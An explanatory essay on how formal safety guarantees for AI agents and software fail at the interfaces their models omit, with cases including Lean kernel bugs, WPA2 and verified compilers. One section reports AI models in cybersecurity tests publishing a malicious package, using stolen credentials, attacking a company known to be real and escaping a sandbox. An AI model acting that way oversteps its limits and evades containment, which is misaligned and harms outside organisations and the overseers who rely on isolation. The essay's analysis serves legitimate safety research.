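# Why safety guarantees that hold inside a formal system fail at its boundaries

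## What a formal safety guarantee promises

A formal safety guarantee is a statement that a system has a given property in every case allowed by a stated model and stated assumptions. A mathematical proof, or an exhaustive check that serves as one, supports the statement. Engineers have obtained such guarantees for compilers, operating-system kernels, cryptographic libraries, and aircraft and railway software. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) reviews some thirty verified systems in actual use. Several research groups are now trying to extend the method to AI systems that spend money, send messages and change files on someone's behalf.

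Suppose a family lets an AI agent book a three-night trip for at most 2,000 euros. Before each payment, a program checks a mathematical proof that the recorded total will stay within the limit. The agent books rooms at 900, 500 and 500 euros, every proof is correct, and the recorded total is 1,900. One hotel then adds a 150-euro service fee that nobody recorded, so the family pays 2,050. The fee is hypothetical, but the trip and its budget come from an example in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), which points out that a payment recorded within budget does not show that the service charged nothing extra. In the paper's design, the payment provider caps each charge, fees included, so the family's protection depends on the provider keeping to the cap.

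An agent of this kind consists of a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, and ordinary software that lets it act through tools. Tools are functions that send an e-mail, search the web, read a file or make a payment. To use one, the language model writes a tool call, a short structured request that names the tool and its inputs (book this hotel, for night 1, at 900 euros). The software runs the function and returns the result as text. The language model reads this tool output and chooses its next call, and this repeats until the task ends. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, and it may follow instructions contained in a web page or an e-mail.

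Formal verification is hard to apply to the language model itself, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges, so most proofs about agents concern the software around the model. Ciliberto and colleagues put a checking program, the Airlock, between the agent and its tools. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) treat the AI as a procedure that may return any action of a declared type, and prove that the surrounding software produces only permitted effects in response. Neither proof requires the agent to be honest or competent.

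### Model, specification, requirement and proof

A proof needs an exactly defined object, and hotels and banks have no exact definition, so whoever wants the guarantee must write a model, a formal description of the system and its surroundings. In the travel example, each state *s* in the model includes the amount spent so far. For each tool, the model gives a relation D(*i*, *s*, *s′*), which holds when a call with input *i*, starting from state *s*, may pass through state *s′*. For a payment of up to *q* euros, the relation allows the recorded total either to stay the same or to rise by *q*.

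The specification is the formal statement that the system must satisfy. Here it is a condition C on states, spent(*s*) ≤ 2,000. A call may run only if its proof establishes the following for every starting state that the agent cannot rule out:

for every *s′*, if D(*i*, *s*, *s′*) then C(*s′*).

For a payment, this means that the recorded total plus *q* must not exceed 2,000. If the hotel's fee had arrived as a payment request, the Airlock would have refused it, because 1,900 + 150 is over the limit. Ciliberto and colleagues also require the model to allow at least one outcome for the call. Without this requirement, a call for which the model lists no outcomes would pass, since any claim about every member of an empty set is true.

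The requirement is what people want to be true in the world. The family wants to pay no more than 2,000 euros, which concerns its bank account, not the state *s*. Even a very small specification can differ from its requirement. Huang and colleagues show what a formal contract looks like with a routine that computes the "non-negative square root of 'x' with precision 'epsilon'", and the same routine can illustrate this difference. The contract requires the result to be non-negative and its square to lie within epsilon of x. If x = 0 and epsilon = 0.01, the answer 0.1 satisfies the contract, although it differs from the true root, 0, by ten times epsilon. If a user took "precision" to mean the error in the root, a correct proof that the routine meets its contract would not establish the accuracy they wanted.

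A formal proof is an argument in a formal language in which each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A proof checker is a program that tests whether the steps do follow. Finding a proof can take long search and ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical, so the person or AI model that found the proof need not be trustworthy. In Lean, a widely used proof system, a small core program called the kernel checks proofs. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project in which no human reviewed any proof. Humans had to review only whether the kernel had accepted the proof and whether the statement proved was the intended one. A failed attempt is much less informative than a success because, as Huang and colleagues stress, it may mean only that the tool could not decide.

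Every guarantee is therefore conditional. If its assumptions hold, the property holds in every modelled case. Huang and colleagues call any verification success "relative" for this reason. In the travel example, if the checker accepts only valid proofs, the tool models include everything the tools can do to the record, and the Airlock runs as described, then recorded spending never exceeds 2,000 euros. Ciliberto and colleagues need further assumptions that link the record to the world to reach a conclusion about the family's money, and their fullest theorem rests on seven assumptions in total.

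Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, conclude that observation cannot refute a sound proof. The proof is a deduction about a model, whereas the claim that a deployed system is secure is empirical. The family's bank statement does not refute the theorem about recorded spending, but it does show that the theorem was a poor reason to expect a bill under 2,000 euros.

### The trusted computing base

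Everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold, and that the guarantee does not itself establish, makes up its trusted computing base. The term comes from computer security, and "trusted" here means only that people depend on the part, whether or not it deserves it. The usual contents are these:

| Part | What a fault in it can do |
|---|---|
| Specification | The proof establishes a property other than the one people need |
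| Proof checker | The checker accepts a "proof" of a false statement |
| Compiler | The machine code behaves differently from the source code in the proof |
| Runtime and libraries | Supporting code returns wrong results to the verified program |
| Operating system | Another program alters the verified program's memory or files |
| Hardware | The processor or memory departs from its formal description |
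| Description of the environment | A service, device or person does something the model leaves out |

The list of assumptions for a real system can be quite specific. seL4 is a microkernel, the small innermost part of an operating system, with a proof that reaches down to its C code and on some processors to the binary. *What the Proofs Assume* lists what must still be correct for the proof to hold: about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of boot code, the hardware, and the behaviour of any device that writes directly to memory. An earlier article, *seL4*, also assumed a correct compiler. The project has since removed that assumption on some processors by using an automatic tool to verify the compiler's output. Each such reduction in the trusted computing base requires a further proof.

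The list of things a guarantee takes on trust tends to be longer than the word "verified" suggests. Huang and colleagues traced the dependencies of HACL\*, a verified cryptographic library. Their table has nine programs, including the verifier, the code generator, the C library and Linux, but only HACL\* and one compiler are verified. Sometimes the unproved assumption is that the running program matches the model. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) presents machine-checked proofs about software that governs AI systems, and lists a faithful runtime among the things to trust. To support that assumption, it compares the runtime with a formal specification on more than 70,000 random instruction sequences and finds no disagreement. This is good evidence, but it comes from testing, not proof, and the conclusion about the running system can be no more certain than the assumption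 it supports.

The compiler matters more when a proof relies on the results of compiled programs. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) reports a Lean proof of how many multiplications this matrix product needs. The proof includes a large finite computation, for which Lean accepted the results of compiled programs without checking them in its kernel. This added Lean's compiler and runtime, a C compiler and an arithmetic library to the trusted computing base. In a toy experiment, a library compiled from an outdated definition led Lean to accept a proof of False, from which any statement follows. In a second version of the main proof, the kernel evaluates every check.

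The checker usually causes the least worry of all these parts. The seL4 page advises readers who doubt the proof to look first at the assumptions about hardware and low-level code, which is sound advice for proofs that people write in good faith. In July 2026, however, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known conjecture about whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reports that Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False three days later, and that the developers pushed a fix an hour after his report. The release notes from Lean (2026) state that a malicious program could have used the bug to prove any theorem. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not share the bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit it together with an unrelated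 bug in nanoda. In September, Lean (2026) announced fixes for three more kernel problems, which adversarial testing with AI had uncovered. Such bugs matter when an agent must supply its own proofs and gains if a false one passes.

One response is to verify the checker too. *Keel* (2026) does this for a checker inside the Linux kernel that examines proofs about small programs before they run there. Its trusted computing base still contains the component that generates the statements to be proved, the formal meaning of the programming language, the description of the kernel's functions, and the C compiler. *Granite* (2026) reports a similar result for hardware, where machine-checked proof removes the need to trust the processor design but not a specification of about 700 lines or a model of the external world. The hotel fee went undetected because of a gap in that kind of model, and further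 proof about the software would not have caught it.

### Three strengths of assurance

People support safety claims with three kinds of evidence, which differ in how many cases they cover. The strongest is a proof that covers every modelled case. The next strongest is a statistical bound, which gives an upper limit on the probability of failure, at a stated confidence, for inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution. The weakest is a set of test results, which shows how the system behaved on the cases tested.

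A statistical bound from testing is much weaker than a proof. If a system fails in none of 3,000 independent random trials, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent (3/3,000). A service that handles a million calls a day could meet that bound and still fail about a thousand times a day. The bound also holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the trials, so it does not cover inputs chosen by an attacker.

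Moon and Varshney call the three levels universal, distributional and empirical, and rank them by the set of adversarial scenarios each covers. The ranking holds within a model, but it doesn't account for the fact that a test exercises the real system, including its compiler, its hardware and the hotel it deals with. Making one trial booking and then checking the bank statement might have exposed the fee that none of the proofs covered. Moon and Varshney's universal guarantee does not cover bugs in the language runtime, the operating system or the hardware, and they recommend a sandbox (a restricted environment for running software) as a second layer beneath it.

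Much of the protection around today's agents comes from monitors and classifiers. A monitor watches what an agent does, or the reasoning it writes down, and raises an alarm or blocks an action. A classifier sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless. When these components rely on learned judgement, they offer the two weaker kinds of assurance. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a hard guarantee needs a model of the environment and a specification to check against it, and a language-model agent typically has neither. It often has a learned estimate of reliability instead.

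A high test score does not ensure a strong formal guarantee. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) examined three classifiers that screen text for language models. The one built on Llama-3.1-8B had the best test score, an AUC of 0.9937, meaning it ranked a random harmful example above a random harmless one more than 99 times in 100. But its probabilistic certificate covered only 80 per cent of a modelled distribution of harmful inputs. For a classifier built on BERT, an older language model, the certificate covered 55 per cent at one alarm threshold and 100 per cent at a more cautious one. These coverage figures apply only to the modelled distribution. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), which bounds how often an AI judge agrees with human ones, explicitly warns against reading its guarantees as "absolute correctness certificates".

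People easily forget such warnings in practice. A deployment that carries out every action its monitor passes relies on the monitor in all cases, including untested and unsampled ones, and only a proof over all cases would justify that much reliance. It is hard to know how many operators believe they have a guarantee that strong, but there is clearer evidence that people read too much into proofs. In February 2018 Murray and van Oorschot found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's FAQ explains that its proofs guarantee no such thing. seL4's developers also caution that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties do not capture. Specialists also leave out the conditions on a proof. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, sums up the formal tradition with the words "if verification says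 a plan is safe, it *is* safe", but this is true only of the modelled plan in the modelled world.

### Interfaces

A system's interfaces are the points where data, control or meaning passes between what a guarantee covers and what it does not. The hotel fee crossed an interface between the hotel's billing and the record of spending. In systems built around AI agents, one interface lies between verified code and the unverified software and hardware it runs on. Another lies between an agent and its monitor, which receives only some of the agent's actions and inputs. A third lies between a classifier and the eventual reader of a text, who may recover its meaning from a different form than the one the classifier received. A fourth is the translation of a requirement from ordinary language into a formal specification, by a person or an AI model. Interfaces also exist between components that are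 each safe alone, where they pass data to one another and share resources.

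## How a guarantee can be true while the system is unsafe

A boundary failure is harm caused by a false assumption about an interface, even though the guarantee is true of its model. The family's 2,050-euro bill is an example. The theorem covered only recorded spending, so anyone who relied on it assumed that the hotel would charge nothing beyond the recorded payments.

Computer scientists described this kind of failure long before AI agents existed. On 5 October 1960 an American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) saw no reason to think that proving the warning software correct would have prevented the alarm.

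Smith argues that people building such a system first form a model of the part of the world it will deal with, keeping some features and leaving out the rest. They then write a specification and a program, both in the model's terms. A proof of correctness shows that any system obeying the program satisfies the specification. Because both depend on the same model, the proof cannot reveal that the model omits something important, such as the moon. Simulations have the same limitation, because their designers build them from the model too. Smith wanted computer scientists to call what a proof establishes "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

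Another example in the paper is a specification that asks for numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Given C = 14, a program that provably meets the specification returns 1 and 14, although the specification's author wanted 2 and 7. If the author then forbids the answer 1, the program may return −1 and −14. The specification omits something the author wanted, even though the model contains no false statement about numbers.

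Smith concluded that nobody had a theory of the relationship between models and the world. A proof can still establish something about the world if people supply facts about it as premises. McCarthy (2009), in *What is a proof?*, separated two claims that both critics and defenders of verification had confused. Verifying how a program's outputs depend on its inputs relies on the programming language and the properties of the program's functions. Verifying how the program performs in the world also requires facts about the world, some of which may be social.

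### Assumptions about the world as premises

The software engineers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave gave such facts a definite place in the argument. Zave recounts that their ideas matured into the framework of "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997), and the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* lists its definitions. A requirement describes the environment as the customer would like the machine to make it. A domain assumption describes the environment as it is, whatever the machine does. A specification describes behaviour that engineers can directly implement and that helps to satisfy the requirement. If K stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement, the developers must show that

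K, S ⊢ R,

which means that R follows logically from K and S together. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach this to students as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) works through the example of a zoo turnstile. A visitor pushes the barrier partway, and it then rotates by itself and lets the visitor in. The controlling computer receives a signal for each coin and each push, and it can lock and unlock the barrier, but it receives no signal when someone enters. The zoo requires that entries never exceed payments, so the computer has to enforce a limit on events it cannot detect.

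Two domain assumptions close the gap. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so there are never more entries than pushes. Nobody can push the barrier while it is locked, so the computer can keep the number of pushes from exceeding the number of coins. Together these give

entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins.

Suppose two children pay one coin and squeeze through on one push. The program has still met its specification, and a proof that it does so would remain correct. The requirement has failed because pushes and entries did not alternate.

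The people who verify the program may never have seen that assumption. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, defines a specification as containing enough information for a programmer to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had argued in 1989 that a formal specification could and should separate software from the world it deals with. *Engineering and Software Engineering* rejects this separation. Developers of a radiotherapy system, for instance, must consider how staff position patients and whether they sometimes confuse one with another. Dijkstra's separation works for proving that a program satisfies S, but concluding that patients are safe also requires K.

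This scheme turns the definition of boundary failure into a test. To classify an accident as a boundary failure, an investigator must name the guarantee, confirm that it is true of its model, identify the false interface assumption, and show that the harm depended on that assumption being false. The last condition would not be met if the family would have overspent in the same way without the hotel fee.

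### From the record to the world

In October 2026, Ciliberto and colleagues published a framework that turns this scheme into conditions on an AI agent's tools. Before each tool call, the Airlock checks a proof about a recorded state *s*. The family cares about *w*, the configuration of the real system and its surroundings, including the charges on its bank account. A relation ρ(*w*, *s*) holds when *s* is a valid description of *w*.

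A description can be valid without being exact. In the trip example, let paid(*w*) be the amount the family has actually paid, and let ρ(*w*, *s*) mean paid(*w*) ≤ spent(*s*), so that the record is an upper bound on the amount paid. The clause C(*s*) is still spent(*s*) ≤ 2,000, and the requirement, Safe(*w*), is paid(*w*) ≤ 2,000.

**Coverage** is the condition that the model includes every effect an operation can really have. Let E(*i*, *s*, *s′*) hold when a call with input *i*, starting from *s*, can really reach *s′*, and let Ξ(*i*, *s*) mean that the model allows at least one outcome for the call. Then, for every *i*, *s* and *s′*,

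if Ξ(*i*, *s*) and E(*i*, *s*, *s′*), then D(*i*, *s*, *s′*).

The tool's model D must allow every change the call can make to the record at any moment while it runs. Suppose the agent has spent 1,400 euros and books the third room at 500. The model allows the total to stay at 1,400 or rise to 1,900, so the agent proves that the clause will hold. But the payment tool records whatever the hotel charges, which is 650 with its fee, so the recorded total becomes 2,050. The record is accurate and breaks the clause, although the proof was valid for the outcomes in the model.

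If the model had allowed for a fee of up to 150 euros, the agent would have had to prove that 1,400 + 650 ≤ 2,000, which is false, and the Airlock would have refused the call. A model can safely include outcomes that never happen, but including too many can block acceptable actions. If it allowed for a fee of any size, for example, the agent could never prove that a booking was within budget.

**Fidelity** is the condition that the record remains a true description of the world. It needs a relation that follows both together: Ê(*i*, *w*, *s*, *w′*, *s′*) holds when a call that starts with world *w* and record *s* can reach world *w′* and record *s′*. The condition is then

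if ρ(*w*, *s*), Ξ(*i*, *s*) and Ê(*i*, *w*, *s*, *w′*, *s′*), then ρ(*w′*, *s′*).

A record that describes the world before an operation must still describe it during and after the operation, and while the Airlock waits between calls. This condition fails in the family's original bill. After the unrecorded fee, the account shows 2,050 but the record still shows 1,900, so ρ no longer holds. The clause is still true of the record, and nobody reading the log would find anything wrong.

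Whether fidelity holds depends on what a record means. If a hotel confirms a booking on Monday and cancels it on Tuesday, a record that says "the booking is confirmed" becomes false, but "the hotel confirmed the booking on Monday" is still true. Fidelity also depends on the order of operations. Ciliberto and colleagues describe payment software that records an instruction before sending it, so that during a payment the account cannot change before the record does.

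**Adequacy** is the condition that satisfying the specification is enough to satisfy the requirement:

if ρ(*w*, *s*) and C(*s*), then Safe(*w*).

For the trip, paid(*w*) ≤ spent(*s*) and spent(*s*) ≤ 2,000 together give paid(*w*) ≤ 2,000. Now suppose the record has separate fields for rooms and fees, and whoever wrote the clause limited only the rooms. The record shows 1,900 for rooms and 150 for fees, both correct, and the tool models allow for both. The clause holds because 1,900 ≤ 2,000, but the family has paid 2,050. More accurate records would not help, because the clause does not limit fees.

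If coverage, fidelity and adequacy all hold, compliance in the formal system implies safety in the world. The world-safety theorem in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* states that, under these three conditions, Safe(*w*) holds at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. The theorem also assumes that the proof checker is sound, that the Airlock runs as specified, and that the Airlock's own steps start the contract correctly and preserve the clause between calls.

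The proof is by induction on the operations. At the start, the record describes the world and satisfies the clause. Suppose both are true just before a tool call. The checker has accepted a proof that every modelled outcome satisfies C, and by coverage the real outcome is one of the modelled ones, so C(*s′*) holds. By fidelity, ρ(*w′*, *s′*) also holds, and Safe(*w′*) then follows by adequacy.

### Isolation

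The actual effects a tool call can have may depend on which agent is present. Suppose the agent finds the family's card number in an old e-mail and uses it to pay the hotel 150 euros for a late check-out through the hotel's website. No call has passed through the Airlock. The account shows 2,050 euros but the record shows 1,900, so fidelity has failed. If the record took its total directly from the bank, it would jump to 2,050 without any modelled cause, and coverage would fail instead.

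Engineers could try to include such payments in the models. But if the models had to allow for everything any agent might do with the card, overspending would be a possible outcome of every operation, and the Airlock could approve nothing. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore add **isolation**, the condition that an agent can affect the protected system only through the checked interface. Write E_α for the effects that a tool can have while agent α is running, and E₀ for its effects while none of the agent's processes runs. Isolation implies that

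if E_α(*i*, *s*, *s′*), then E₀(*i*, *s*, *s′*),

and the same for the joint relation Ê. The agent chooses which calls to request, but its presence adds nothing to what each call can do. Engineers can then establish coverage and fidelity once, without the agent, and rely on them for every agent, including a malicious one.

Isolation is sufficient for this purpose, but not always necessary. The family could let the agent directly use a card with a 100-euro limit, provided the record counted those 100 euros as spent from the beginning. Isolation also restrains only the agent, so the hotel can still add a fee.

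The *w* in these formulas is an element of a set of configurations that somebody has defined, so the theorem does not refute Smith's argument, which Ciliberto and colleagues cite, that a proof never relates a model to the world. Their theorem identifies which statements about the hotel, the bank and the payment provider people must support by means other than proof. That list is manageable for a travel budget, but researchers disagree about whether anyone could complete it for the whole environment of an advanced AI system.

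### Failures that resemble boundary failures

An unsound proof is one that a checker accepts although its conclusion is false. When a bug in Lean's kernel let a proof of False through, the fault was in the proof system and did not require an error by a hotel or bank. Whether such a bug makes a guarantee false depends on the guarantee. If an unsound proof supports the claim "this booking keeps the recorded total within 2,000", the claim is false in its own model, so the guarantee itself has failed. The world-safety theorem assumes that the checker is sound, so it remains true when the checker is faulty. In that case, the bug makes the theorem's assumption about the interface between the agent and the checker false.

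A counterexample inside the guaranteed region is a case where every assumption holds but the property fails. If the Airlock approved a 150-euro payment from a recorded total of 1,900, and the tool then behaved as modelled, the total could reach 2,050. Such a case refutes the guarantee, and the likely cause is an unsound proof. A statistical bound, however, allows for some failures, so a classifier with a failure rate below 0.1 per cent may let through a harmful text from the stated distribution without refuting the bound.

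In specification gaming, an AI system satisfies the literal objective in a way that defeats its purpose. This overlaps with inadequacy. If the clause limits room prices but not fees, an agent may learn to choose cheap rooms with high fees. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that an agent optimising within the clauses exploits the cases where they differ from the intended protection. The resulting harm is a boundary failure if someone has proved compliance with the clauses, but not if the objective is only a score used in training, because then there is no guarantee to fail. Inadequacy can also cause harm without gaming, for example if the agent picks the hotel for its location and happens to incur the fee.

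Distribution shift occurs when a system's inputs in use differ from those in its training or testing. The distribution is one of a statistical bound's stated assumptions, so harm from a shift is a boundary failure of that bound. A proof over all inputs holds regardless of how often each one occurs, but it can stop applying if the system's surroundings change, as when a hotel that never charged fees introduces them.

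### The attack on WPA2

WPA2 is a security protocol for Wi-Fi. A device and an access point run a four-message handshake to agree on a secret key, then encrypt their traffic with it. Researchers proved both the handshake and the encryption method secure. More than a decade later, in 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2 with key reinstallation attacks.

*Countering the Kracks Caused by Cracking the Counters* explains that the attack exploits how the protocol handles lost messages. When the device receives the third message, it installs the key, starts a counter for the packets it will encrypt, and confirms with the fourth message. If the fourth message does not arrive, the access point resends the third, and the device reinstalls the same key and resets its counter. An attacker between the device and the access point can cause this by blocking the fourth message.

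The reset is dangerous because the device combines each packet with a stream of bits computed from the key and the counter. The same key and counter value produce the same stream. If the device encrypts packets P₁ and P₂ with one stream, giving C₁ and C₂, then

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂,

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The stream has cancelled out, so an attacker who knows or guesses P₁ can calculate P₂ without the key.

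Both proofs were correct. The handshake proof established that the key stays secret and that each side knows whom it is talking to, and both properties held during the attack. The encryption proof assumed that no counter value repeats under one key. The conclusion that Wi-Fi traffic was confidential therefore also depended on devices never resetting the counter for a key already in use. The handshake proof could not establish this, because its model did not include the installation of keys.

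The attack therefore meets the definition, with the false assumption at the interface where the handshake passes a key to the encryption. The standard was flawed, but that does not explain why two correct proofs failed to expose the flaw. The definition also has to include assumptions nobody wrote down, since the missing premise appeared in neither proof and became necessary only when people relied on both. *Countering the Kracks* later used a wider model, in which an attacker can exploit repeated counter values. The attacks appeared in that model when there were no countermeasures, and the paper proved that certain countermeasures prevent them.

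### AI models that had internet access by mistake

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reported that the company's AI models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an AI model must break into a machine in a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests.

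Claude Mythos 5 caused one of the incidents. Inside the fictional environment, it found instructions for a made-up company's employees to install a software package that did not exist, so it published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to enter the company's database.

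*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) added a fourth incident and concluded that none of the four would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. The safety argument deliberately relied on isolation. The AI models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards so that testers could measure what they could do, and Anthropic acknowledged in July that this is safe only if the test environment is contained.

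These incidents were not boundary failures by the strict definition, because nobody had proved a guarantee about a model of the system. If every false belief about a system counted, the term would cover most accidents. But a proof would have made no difference. The statement "If the machines have no route to the internet, an attack cannot travel over the internet to an outsider" is true almost by definition, and a formally checked version would still have been true on the day the package went online. The incidents are an informal counterpart of a boundary failure, in which the false assumption was that the machines were isolated. They are also good evidence of how easily people can make that mistake, since neither company noticed it until the review in July, although the earliest of the four incidents dates from January.

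The open connection made the harm possible, but the AI models' conduct contributed to it. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, reasoning that the AI models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In September it withdrew much of that explanation. It had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from one incident, and they judged 79 per cent of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the AI model had clearly identified only about 1 per cent as signs of the real internet in its written reasoning. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise.

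Instructing the AI model to stay in scope was less reliable than isolating it would have been. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came last, but in only 40 per cent when three of its own turns followed the reminder. The prompt's false statement about the internet may even have done harm by giving the AI models a reason to dismiss evidence that their targets were real.

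Two other incidents from the same summer help show the limits of this category. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so no assumption of isolation was false, and the AI model's conduct must explain more of what happened. OpenAI's AI models, by contrast, were in a test environment that was meant to be isolated, but the isolation depended on the software enforcing it. The models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software vulnerability, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

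## Verified programs that run on unverified software

The isolation around OpenAI's test environment failed because it depended on software with an unknown flaw. Verified programs also depend on unverified software. A proof about a program usually assumes that the operating system, the compiler and the runtime (supporting code that manages memory while the program runs) work correctly. Several groups have tested verified programs to see which of these assumptions fail in practice.

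### How a proved program becomes a running one

Many verified programs begin as definitions in a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq). Dima (2025) points out in *Compiling Lean programs with Rocq's extraction pipeline* that checking a proof about a program does not require running it. The proof can therefore be finished before any executable exists.

To produce an executable, Rocq and Lean first erase the proofs, which do not affect what the program computes. Rocq then translates the rest into an ordinary language such as OCaml, a step called extraction, and that language's compiler compiles the result. Lean has its own compiler, which optimises the program, adds memory management and produces C code for a C compiler. Extraction adds less new code to the trusted computing base, but the resulting program can run more slowly. When Dima sent a small set of Lean programs through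 Rocq's extraction, they ran roughly 2.5 times slower than with Lean's compiler.

The executable must also interact with the outside world. Developers often write a shim, a thin layer of ordinary code between the verified program and the operating system. When the verified program outputs a message to send, the shim makes the system calls that send it. The program may make foreign-function calls, which run functions written in another language. In Lean, for example, a library author can give a function a logical definition for proofs and a faster C implementation for the executable. Numbers can differ between the proof and the machine, because whole numbers in logic have no upper limit and real numbers are exact, while a processor stores each number in a fixed number of bits. In each case, the proof relies on a description of what the machine runs, often without any proof that the description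 is accurate.

### Bugs around three verified distributed systems

A distributed system is a group of computers that cooperate over a network, often so that a service keeps running when one of them crashes. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi implement protocols that make several servers behave like a single one. Chapar stores data with causal consistency, which means a client that sees an effect can also see its cause.

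The researchers read the code, specifications and documentation, and formed hypotheses about what might be wrong. They also tested the systems with a fuzzer, a program that automatically creates unusual conditions, in this case by reordering and duplicating network packets, interrupting disk writes and making system calls fail. They found 16 bugs: 11 in the shim layer, 2 in specifications and 3 in verification tools. They found none in the verified protocols, although they searched specifically for protocol bugs and spent more than eight months on the work.

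One of the shim bugs affected how a Verdi server recovers from a crash. The server records each event in a log on disk, and after every 1,000 events it saves a snapshot of its whole state and clears the log. If the server crashes after 2,500 events, the snapshot contains the effects of the first 2,000 and the log contains the other 500.

1. The server restarts, and the shim asks the operating system to open the snapshot file.
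2. The operating system is briefly short of memory and returns an error.
3. The shim treats the error as a sign that no snapshot exists, which would be true only if the server had crashed before its first 1,000 events.
4. The shim rebuilds the state from the 500 logged events alone.
5. The server answers its clients as if the first 2,000 events had never happened.

The proof assumed that a recovering server gets back the state it saved, but the real recovery step could have another outcome, which the model left out.

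Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its shim used UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could overwrite a new value with an old one, and a client could then see an effect without its cause. This violated causal consistency, the property that had been proved. Chapar's developers replied, correctly, that the theorem holds if the network behaves as their formal semantics requires, but UDP does not behave that way.

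Nine of the 11 shim bugs made servers crash or hang. The proofs for Verdi and Chapar were not meant to show that servers would keep responding, so these crashes contradicted no theorem. They still matter to users, since the main reason to copy a service onto several machines is to keep it available. One crash occurred in code generated from a verified definition. If a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server built a list of the missing entries using a function that called itself once for each entry. Each unfinished call used some of the stack, a limited region of memory that the proof did not account for, and the stack eventually ran out.

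The bugs in specifications and tools did not make the existing servers misbehave, but they allowed faulty programs to pass verification. IronFleet's specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the code that removes duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug, because they did not understand the specified property to include exactly-once behaviour.

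Two faults in IronFleet's tools together caused its build tool to pass every program, including programs that asserted a false statement. The package paired a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed. The build tool then read a message reporting no errors and stopped before the next message, which reported the crash.

The study shows that a few hundred lines of connecting code can cause serious failures even when the protocol appears to be correct. It cannot show that interfaces are less reliable than the operating system, the core of the verifier or the hardware, because it did not cover bugs in those parts.

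### A verified compiler

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves the behaviour of programs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it and other C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the outputs and compared the results. If two results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 compiler teams.

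CompCert mistranslated the expression −1 <= (1 && x). The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and should return 1, but the compiled code returned 0. That answer would be correct if the comparison were unsigned, because −1 would then become 2³² − 1 in 32 bits. This bug and five similar ones were in unverified code in CompCert's front end, the part that first reads and interprets a program.

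Two other bugs arose because CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. CompCert generated an instruction containing −44,432, but the instruction has only 16 bits for that number and can hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. The assembler, which turns such instructions into machine code, rejected the output, so no faulty executable resulted.

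A compiler's front end interprets a program, and its middle end then optimises it. Yang and colleagues found middle-end bugs in every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert. After CompCert's main developer extended the proof to some of the code behind its front-end bugs, about six CPU-years of testing found no wrong translations in the development version. This is strong evidence that this version correctly translates the kinds of program Csmith generates, which did not include strings, floating-point numbers or recursion.

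### Lean-zip and its runtime

Lean-zip is a Lean version of zlib, a widely used library for compressing data. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems covers every byte array smaller than a gigabyte:

decompress(compress(*data*)) = *data*.

This is a useful guarantee about files that lean-zip has compressed, but it does not cover a file that an attacker has constructed by hand.

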